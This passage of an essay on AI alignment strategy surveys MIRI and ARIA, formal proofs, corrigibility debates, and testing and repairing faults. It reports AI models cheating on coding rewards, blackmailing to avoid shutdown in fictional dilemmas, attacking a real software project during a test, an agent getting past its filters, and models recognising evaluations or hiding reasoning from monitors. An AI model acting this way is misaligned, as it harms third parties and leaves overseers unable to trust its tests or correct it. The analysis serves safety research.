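The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recounts that Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It published its first research agenda in 2014.

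MIRI's *2018 Update*, written mainly in the voice of its director, Nate Soares, calls the aim of this work "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, Soares recalls wondering as a child how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about such questions, but later ones worked out concepts that any student can now learn. Soares thought that people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He wanted developers to have a clear view of the problem before they tried to build an aligned AI, though he did not expect the theory to tell them directly how to build one.

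In 2017, MIRI added a more ambitious project, the search for an entirely new way of building AI that didn't rely on gradient descent. Developers use gradient descent to train today's systems by gradually adjusting their internal numbers. MIRI's researchers expected an AGI built on the same principles to be too opaque to align. They kept most of the work secret and hired engineers to speed it up, because they thought it was urgent. Soares wrote in 2018 that none of them expected the research "to die soon".

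Two years later, he reported that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him as unsure whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI might arrive.

A shortage of money does not explain this failure. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020, had received more than $6 million that year, described its funding as good, and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. But a small institute working mostly in secret is a limited test of whether theory can solve alignment, because outsiders could not correct its mistakes or build on its successes. MIRI also continued to support some of its older theoretical research, so only one line of its work had failed.

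MIRI made a larger change in its strategy update for 2024, which ranked policy and public communication above research. The update gave two main reasons: MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In a poll in late 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At one meeting in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

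MIRI's new aim was an international halt that would last until people understood AI far better and could justify their confidence in it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes its leaders as more hopeful about such agreements than before, though only relatively speaking. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the strategy update. She wrote that research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term, and that technical evidence would do more than public argument to persuade regulators and AI companies.

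Most searchers in Simon's theory lower their standards when a search goes badly, but MIRI tried to get more time instead. This makes sense if, as its leaders believed, every available method is worse than having no superintelligence. MIRI's history therefore supports the third premise of the argument against holding out, that the ideal solution is unlikely to arrive in time, but not the claim that a weaker method would be safe.

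### How AI overtook a British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the paper that defined the approach. The first of the programme's three strands would build mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools. The third would apply the resulting gatekeeper to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped success would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

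ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025, just before the deadline for its main phase. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that over the previous year every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because AI companies would soon produce many of the same abilities without its help. When ARIA's technology chief asked whether they could simply stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

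ARIA changed its plan for applications soon afterwards. It had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that this plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had since ruled this out. ARIA dropped its next call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

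Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that ARIA has moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. She also says that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand before the main work on it had started, so the original plan was never fully tested. ARIA had not run out of money or found that guaranteed safe AI was impossible. AI progress overtook the plan in two ways. AI that could write proofs was arriving sooner than ARIA had expected, which made the technical goal easier to reach. But companies were also releasing powerful systems without gatekeepers, which can only prevent harm from systems placed behind them.

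Both programmes also misjudged timelines. In 2018, MIRI's researchers expected their new work to last and hoped it might eventually lead to progress on all the basic alignment problems, but within two years they had dropped it as their main effort. ARIA's planners underestimated how fast AI in general would advance. The value of waiting for a proof depends heavily on when it will come, so these errors are a reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about the date.

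### Proof has become cheap

The best reason to expect more from the next few years is that AI can now write formal proofs on a scale that no group of people could match. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean, and a small, trusted program checks every step. Translating a long proof into Lean used to take years, because proofs written for human readers leave out steps that seem obvious, and all of those steps had to be filled in.

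Work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, shows how much faster formalizing a proof has become. Mathematicians began a joint project to translate the proof into Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years. In 2026, dozens of AI agents did it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to be proved.

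A month or so later, the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of a much larger result, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages and was written by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of AI agents took 24 days and produced about 43 million lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many minor errors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that in one case the team had to replace a published argument.

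AI can prove things about software too. *Lean*, a talk by the language's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a file-compression program, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. In April 2026, de Moura presented a project to do the same for Signal, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people.

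These results remove one of the main objections to provable safety. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. They hoped AI would take over much of this work, and it now has. Developers also don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

There has been much less progress on alignment itself. The closest work of 2026 seems to be on the theory of machine learning, which studies how well systems learn from data. *VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for research in that field, discusses another project that has used AI to help build a formal library of known results. Translating these results into Lean revealed hidden assumptions and missing steps in the standard accounts. But systems that write formal proofs generally start from a fixed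 statement to prove, and there is no agreed statement for alignment.

### The specification gap

Mathematicians had a precise statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before anyone could prove it. That statement was already in Lean's main library, so Anthropic could use a program to confirm that the AI had proved the right theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same proof, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Nobody has a comparable statement for alignment. If someone could write down precisely what it means for an AI to be safe, AI agents might well find a proof.

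Mistakes in a formal statement can be hard to notice even in mathematics. If somebody translating Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean accidentally required *n* to be greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would meet both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that tests of existing AI provers have found errors that change what the AI is proving. In its own design, one agent writes and reviews the main statement, which then stays fixed while another agent looks for the proof. *AIProver* (2026) likewise uses Lean for what it can check, such as whether a proof is complete, and a separate judge to decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the original.

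A human checking a long proof can skip most of it. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that hides everything used only inside proofs, so a person can concentrate on the definitions that could change what a theorem means. Ammann makes the same point about verifying AI systems. As machines take over the search for proofs, whether people can trust the result depends more and more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully.

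Examining them is much harder when the subject is human welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

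If developers use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, an AI that is good at finding plans will also find those that keep complaints low without helping anyone, perhaps by making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The hospital pump in the earlier example could not look for gaps in its specification, so it could do harm only by accident. A more capable AI therefore needs a more accurate specification.

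The AI could also learn the specification from people. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI's early agenda called for this because "beneficial behavior" was so hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data on human choices fit several accounts of what people want, even with unlimited data. For example, someone who never eats meat may dislike the taste or object to killing animals. An AI that watched only their meals could not tell which, but the difference would matter if it had to make decisions about farms.

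AI may still help people write better specifications by suggesting them, criticising them, or finding cases where two versions conflict. In the pump example, an AI with medical knowledge might have brought up sleeping pills. But this help requires more trust than a proof does, because no simple program can check whether a specification has left something out. A misaligned AI could deliberately leave a gap unmentioned. Ammann lists how much ARIA's programme can gain from AI as an open question, since this depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

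Proofs that take little effort can also speed up the search for the right definition, such as the formula for an agent that accepts shutdown, which researchers at MIRI failed to find. With today's provers, they could write down a candidate and perhaps learn the same day that it had an absurd consequence. This would eliminate bad definitions faster, but somebody would still have to think of a good one and recognise that it was good.

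How much time faster proofs save depends on how much of the delay comes from the proof stage. Suppose that a proof of safety needed ten years of work on the specification, then ten on the world model and twenty on the proof itself. If AI cut the last stage to a few weeks, the total wait would fall from forty years to about twenty, because the first two stages would take as long as before. The real figures are unknown, but the results of 2026 are mostly about the last stage, so they should shorten the total wait by a smaller proportion than they shorten the proof stage.

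A narrower specification would be easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from none to one that captures everything people might want in every situation, and they do not think safety requires the most complete kind. A sovereign AI would need a nearly complete specification, whether or not there is only one right set of values. For a corrigible AI, which people can correct, it might be enough to prove that certain limits hold.

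### What partial proofs can do

Engineers have already proved useful limits for parts of larger systems. A US military research programme called HACMS used seL4, a verified version of the small program at the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that such verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the system, but AI now reduces that effort.

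ARIA is trying to extend this success. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a barrier that controls what passes between a computer and a network. Messages in power grids, water systems and air traffic control once went through dedicated wires but now travel over the internet, so a fault in a firewall could let an attacker in. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to ways of containing AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a call for verified security software in which an independent team attacks each system the developers produce.

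Work on containment is directly relevant to failures like the one behind OpenAI's second pause, when an agent got past its filters. A filter is much smaller than the AI behind it, and engineers can specify its job fairly precisely, for example by listing the only addresses the AI may contact. A verified filter would have stopped the agent if the specification had covered the route the agent used. Such a filter would not stop an AI from persuading a staff member to carry a message out.

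Even a verified component can fail if the hardware beneath it doesn't behave as the proof assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware to make it misbehave. Some researchers therefore want to verify systems from the chips and sensors upwards, so that attackers have fewer assumptions to exploit.

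Other limited proofs could help countries trust an agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, and machines that provably cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens. Rivals could check such a proof instead of relying on each other's word, which might make it easier to enforce a limit on AI development. Ammann warns that they would also need good reason to believe that the proof applied to the machine actually in use. They might need to check this without seeing each other's secrets.

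Dalrymple and colleagues want researchers to work on everything from simple tests to full guarantees, so that the best protection available is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives. They never propose waiting for a complete proof before using weaker methods. Several of the partial proofs they suggest would be most useful to a developer who has decided not to wait. For instance, a remote off switch that provably works makes it easier to correct an imperfect AI, as long as somebody notices in time that the AI needs to be switched off.

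## Whether a deployed system's faults can be found and fixed

To correct a faulty AI, developers have to do more than switch it off. They also have to observe the fault, find its cause, repair it, and check that the repair worked. The fault has to show up in a test or in use while its effects are still survivable. To find the cause, developers need to understand how training shapes behaviour well enough to connect the fault to something they did. The repair has to remove that cause, since otherwise it may remove only the behaviour that revealed the fault. To check the repair, they need a test that the repair itself has not made unreliable.

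Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on alignment strategy, gives an everyday example of a fault that was found but only partly fixed. While Anthropic was training Claude 3.7, tests showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, earning its reward without doing the intended work. Engineers adjusted the training. The finished model still took annoying shortcuts, but Anthropic judged it worth releasing.

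If each of the four steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 96.1% of the time. In the earlier example of a government with no rivals, deployment became the better choice only if engineers corrected more than 96.25% of serious faults. Even 99% reliability at each step would fall just short of that, and the engineers would still have to reverse the harm.

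### Christiano's basin of attraction

Correction is easier if the AI helps with it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano considers an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term wishes. When the overseer presses the off button, the AI turns off because that is what the overseer wants. It can work this out, and can tell that people dislike being lied to, without detailed knowledge of human values. Christiano thinks recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a clever deception, so an AI capable of the deception should also be able to predict that the overseer would object.

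An AI that only roughly understands its overseer's wishes can still know that the overseer would like it to understand them better. It will therefore help people correct its errors, and if it designs a successor, it will want the successor to match those wishes more closely than it does. Christiano calls corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction" because many imperfect starting points lead towards the same acceptable result. Developers need only get close enough for this process to begin.

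This would not work for an AI that had its own long-term goals and accepted correction only because doing so currently served them. Christiano says even a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's would make the AI and the overseer adversaries. His argument therefore applies to corrigible AI but not to a sovereign.

In a toy model of the basin, an AI starts 4 units away from perfect corrigibility and stops helping with corrections if it gets more than 6 units away. In each round of development, the AI and its developers halve the error, and then new abilities add 1 unit. The error falls from 4 to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and approaches 2. It never reaches zero, but the AI stays well within the 6-unit basin.

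Christiano admits that he is simplifying. Some small changes to a mind would still throw it out of the basin, so developers would have to design the AI to make such changes unlikely. An AI that has learned to be corrigible could also fail in situations unlike its training, and he does not think corrigibility protects against this. He wrote that researchers could already write code reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably", and someone holding out for proof would object to that qualification.

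Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it surpasses them and reach an extreme conclusion. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI would not treat it as one more belief to re-examine. Neither could test this in 2017, and it remains hard to test because it concerns systems more capable than those people can safely experiment on.

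### When the visible faults run out

Jeremy Gillen thinks the corrigibility basin gives developers false confidence. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he imagines the builders of the first cargo ship of its kind. They can test it on a lake as often as they like, but must then promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests soon reveal leaks, drag and poor balance, which the builders fix. But the lake has no large waves, salt or rust, so a ship that passes every test may still break up at sea.

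Careful builders can succeed by estimating the greatest force a wave could exert, working out how strong each part must be, and testing the parts separately. Gillen argues that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Builders who only change the design until each visible problem goes away have almost no chance.

Gillen compares the storm to an AI's situation after it has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has improved itself with its engineers' approval, learned from its mistakes, and thought hard about its reasons for acting. Developers test it before most of this has happened. A person may not discover an ambition until it comes within reach, or may keep a habit that pleased their parents until they examine it and drop it. Gillen expects an AI to change in similar ways, which no early test would show.

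He also thinks AI developers are worse placed than shipbuilders to make repairs. The easiest way to stop a model misbehaving is to train it on examples of the misbehaviour. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the model to pass the test, in which case developers lose the evidence that anything was wrong.

The toy model behaves very differently if a quarter of the error is invisible. Developers keep halving the visible part, which settles at 1.5 units. The hidden part starts at 1 unit and grows by a quarter of a unit each round because nobody corrects it. After 14 rounds the total error passes 6 units and the AI leaves the basin. For most of that time the visible error is low and steady, so the developers have no reason to think anything is wrong.

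Gillen accepts that better tools increase the chance of success a little, but he expects their benefit to run out quickly. One proposal is to let the AI gain ability slowly and keep testing it, but he answers that an AI better at research than people could work out that it was being tested. Another is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but he replies that an AI can't write about a motive it hasn't discovered yet. An honest AI could warn its developers about future problems, but it would be guessing, much as the developers are.

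In the online discussion, a reader asked why the AI could not report such problems as it began to notice them. Gillen agreed that it could in some cases, though he thought most such changes would happen quickly once the AI turned its attention to them. The reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with growing doubts. Gillen accepted that this was a decent comparison and that pastors sometimes catch the process in time.

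He concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reaches this conclusion by imagining designs for an AI that would pass every available test and still go wrong later, then judging roughly how plausible they are. He concedes that looking for flaws this way can produce too many far-fetched ones. His argument is a strong reason not to infer safety from a lack of visible faults, but it gives much weaker support for near-certain failure. He sees one good outcome, in which engineers realise that they can no longer find the faults, stop, and develop a kind of AI whose beliefs and desires they can read.

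### Problems nobody looks for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had made a broader case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can earn the money by fixing errors or by turning off the messages. Over time the dashboard looks better while customers' programs fail silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, has the same weakness. It rewards an AI for being good and also for having faults that the raters overlook. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

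A fault can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to ask about it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build at home. The design works and spreads around the world, but people later discover that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have told them if they had asked. In other cases people ask the right question too late. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but its damage to health became clear only after decades of widespread use.

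Expert advice helps only if the person receiving it can tell good advice from bad. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, while another says it is part of a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him.

Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway. This is advice about where extra research would do the most good. It doesn't show how often trial and error fails, and someone still has to do the trial and error where it works.

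Max Harms answered him in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines a human-level AI running as a thousand cooperating copies, with an extremely cautious team reading its thoughts and probing its internals. He gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability leads to disaster, 50% that deception does, and 70% that confusion about what corrigibility means does. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

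0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

Harms describes his numbers as thinking out loud, and he believes that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether failure is certain. A developer who accepted his estimate of an 11% chance of success should wait if waiting offered better odds.

Harms compares testing an AI's motives to testing whether a student knows algebra. A student who passes one test may have cheated, but the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Each success is further evidence that the student knows algebra. His imagined critics reply that a test of ability does not reveal motives, and that an AI can fake its motives when it knows somebody is watching. Harms thinks the testers could sometimes make the AI believe that nobody was watching.

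Tests in the past year have exposed many real failures that developers would otherwise have missed. One reader argued that people who measure an easy proxy for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related so badly that they should ignore the measurement. Given what the tests found, this argument seems too strong, but it works better as a warning about good results, which are much harder to interpret than bad ones.

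### The first critical try

Yudkowsky objects that every test before the first critical try involves an AI with no real chance to seize power, so good results may be weak evidence of how the AI will act once it has that chance.

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it beforehand from experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, try different remedies, and measure how well they understand what is going on inside a system. He also thinks there may never be a single decisive try, since dangerous abilities could arrive gradually in many systems. He is more worried that nothing forces a company to learn these lessons, because it can ignore a troubling experiment in a way that bridge builders can't ignore a collapse.

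Earlier tests are more informative the better their results transfer to critical use. Suppose a method passes 3,000 harmless tests, so that by the 3/*n* rule it probably fails less than 0.1% of the time in similar situations. Suppose also that the first critical use has a 20% chance of differing from the tests in a way that matters, and that the method would then fail half the time. The risk of failure in that first use is about 10%, and a million more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. An experiment that reduced the chance of such a difference from 20% to 5% would cut the risk to about 2.5%.

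This makes experiments on that difference the most valuable. For instance, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault, then find out which changes in situation trigger it and which methods detect it. They still have to judge whether the planted fault resembles one that would arise by accident in a much more capable system.

### Many partial checks

*Putting up Bumpers* states the good-enough strategy most plainly. Under this strategy, Anthropic would accept that its first attempt to align a model might fail and rely on catching the failure. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters, so that even a badly aimed ball can hit some pins. The essay gives its author's own opinions, but the approach already guides much of Anthropic's safety research.

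Developers would train a model with existing methods and examine it several times during training. They would try to provoke bad behaviour, read the model's written reasoning, and use interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. They would look for the cause of any warning sign, go back to a point in training before the problem arose, and try again. They would release the model only when the warnings had stopped, and keep monitoring it. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans.

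The strategy depends mainly on the hypothesis that some known technique would reveal a dangerously misaligned early AGI before it did irreversible harm. Three more claims explain why this work should come first: ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system; existing methods can probably produce an aligned one, at least in good conditions; and researchers are unlikely to develop a theory soon that predicts which attempts will succeed. The failures at MIRI and ARIA support the last claim.

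To support its main hypothesis, the essay points out that there had been almost no cases of naturally arising misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But a fault that escaped every test would appear in this record only if it later did visible harm.

The author acknowledges that the strategy largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". No single check is reliable enough, so the strategy depends on the checks failing in different ways. Suppose each of six checks misses a dangerously misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all six miss it about once in 1,400 cases. But if 5% of such models can defeat every check, the combined miss rate is about 5%, however well the checks work on the rest. *Returning to ARC*, an essay comparing approaches to alignment, suggests that different safeguards probably will fail together,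 once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.

The miss rate matters most when sound models are rare. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass all six checks is sound, assuming that each attempt is an independent draw and that sound models always pass.

| Share of attempts that produce a sound model | Independent checks | Checks with the shared weakness |
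|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 93% | 17% |

A long series of failed attempts is a reason to doubt the model that finally passes, because it suggests that sound models are rare. The attempts also aren't independent, because each time developers adjust the training to remove a warning, they may favour models that merely avoid triggering it. The essay suggests that developers with many excellent and varied checks might repeat this process thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

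Developers can test the checks by having a team that knows all of them build a misaligned model designed to pass them. If the team succeeds, the checks need work. If the team fails, that is weaker evidence that the checks work, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the team can try only a few.

The strategy is meant for AI at about the level of human experts. According to the essay, it will probably break down with systems that reason far better than people. Existing methods may not be able to align those systems, which might also evade the checks in ways nobody has imagined. The hope is that AI researchers from the earlier stage will have found something better by then. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about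 future ones.

### Whether repairs carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a repair. In 2025, Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mostly because Anthropic's training had failed to cover this kind of situation, rather than because it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

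They then tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
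| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of close examples, although it had less than a twenty-eighth of the text and looked much less like the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on the close examples lowered the test score without improving results on separate audits, as Gillen would predict. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

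The quality of the reasons mattered, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

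This is good evidence that some repairs carry over to new situations, but it comes mainly from Anthropic's smaller models, and the researchers cannot fully explain why the methods work. They say their audits are not yet good enough to rule out catastrophic behaviour by Claude.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had first read different documents about how they were meant to behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after a model learned to reason and did not carry over to more realistic tests. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so its results do not refute Anthropic's, but they suggest that the method is sensitive to details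 nobody yet understands.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which the most obvious fix was also narrow and a better one took many experiments to find. The team now spends much of its time looking for the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

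AI can speed up the search for repairs. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as violating privacy, and found training methods that improved the chosen benchmarks in all ten without making the models less capable. But somebody had already identified these failures and built tests for them, and repairing known faults faster does not by itself help find the others.

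### Safer models or better test-takers

An incident in July 2026 showed that developers can know about a fault without having fixed it. During a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to lax security and partly to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its published reports on earlier models.

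Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test to find out what had gone wrong. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. Asking an AI whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether the AI will take that action.

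Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, and their output more often described the replay as a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

The same doubt would apply to any good score from the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

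Testers need to report misbehavior separately for runs in which a model suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't, because the overall rate can hide a large difference between them. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 30 of the other 40. Its overall rate is 3%, although it misbehaves 75% of the time when it suspects nothing. A second model that misbehaves in 3% of runs whether or not it suspects a test would have the same overall rate. Even with separate figures, testers will miss suspicion that the model doesn't put into words.

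A model that suspects it is being tested may behave badly instead of faking good behaviour. Mythos 5, for example, used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model thinks its surroundings aren't real. By the same reasoning, good behaviour under suspicion is weak evidence of alignment, because a well-aligned model and a merely careful one would behave the same way.

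A measured rate of misbehaviour also leaves out whatever the testers fail to detect, so AISI treats its own figures for cheating as lower limits. If a model cheats in 8% of runs, the detector catches every case, and a new version cheats just as often but hides half the cases, the measured rate falls from 8% to 4%, as it would if the developers had halved the cheating.

Faults seem to be getting harder to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, developers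 will have to rely more on interpretability, which is still imprecise.

### How to tell a repaired fault from a hidden one

A real repair should improve behaviour in situations that look nothing like the ones used to make it. Developers can check this by keeping some tests out of training, as Kutasov and colleagues did. They also have to avoid repeatedly using the same tests to choose among repairs, since that would gradually make those tests part of the training.

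A model should also behave well when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, because otherwise its test scores can mislead. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but had become much better at noticing when it was being evaluated. Anthropic had also trained it on dilemmas like those in one of its tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5.

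Researchers can sometimes adjust a model's internal signals to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. If a model that seemed fixed misbehaves again after the adjustment, its earlier good test score was partly due to recognising the test. If misbehaviour stays low, that is evidence that the fault was fixed, provided the adjustment removed the model's awareness of being tested and did not just stop the model from mentioning it. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use can also help, because a hidden fault should appear more often in use than in testing.

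Developers can't judge how much to trust a clean result unless they know how often their checks miss faults. If they plant faults in 20 models, and investigators who don't know which models have them find 18, the checks miss roughly one planted fault in ten. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotaged its work subtly would be a harder and more relevant test.

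All these methods look for faults that already exist. In Gillen's most difficult cases, the fault does not exist yet because the AI has not learned enough or thought long enough to develop it. No examination could find a motive that will form only after next year's research. Developers can repeat all the checks each time an AI gains new abilities, a longer memory or more access, and allow it only a little more freedom each time it passes. This works only if the fault appears while people can still withdraw that freedom.

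## When an early, imperfect choice cannot be undone

If a government keeps a forest this year, it can still let farmers clear it next year, but if it lets them clear it now, it can't get the old forest back. Suppose that biologists will soon know whether the forest's plants contain useful medicines. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares the forest's average value with the value of the crops, and it might favour clearing the land at once. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison leaves out the option of waiting for the biologists and clearing the forest only if they find nothing. Economists call the value of being able to learn before committing the quasi-option value.

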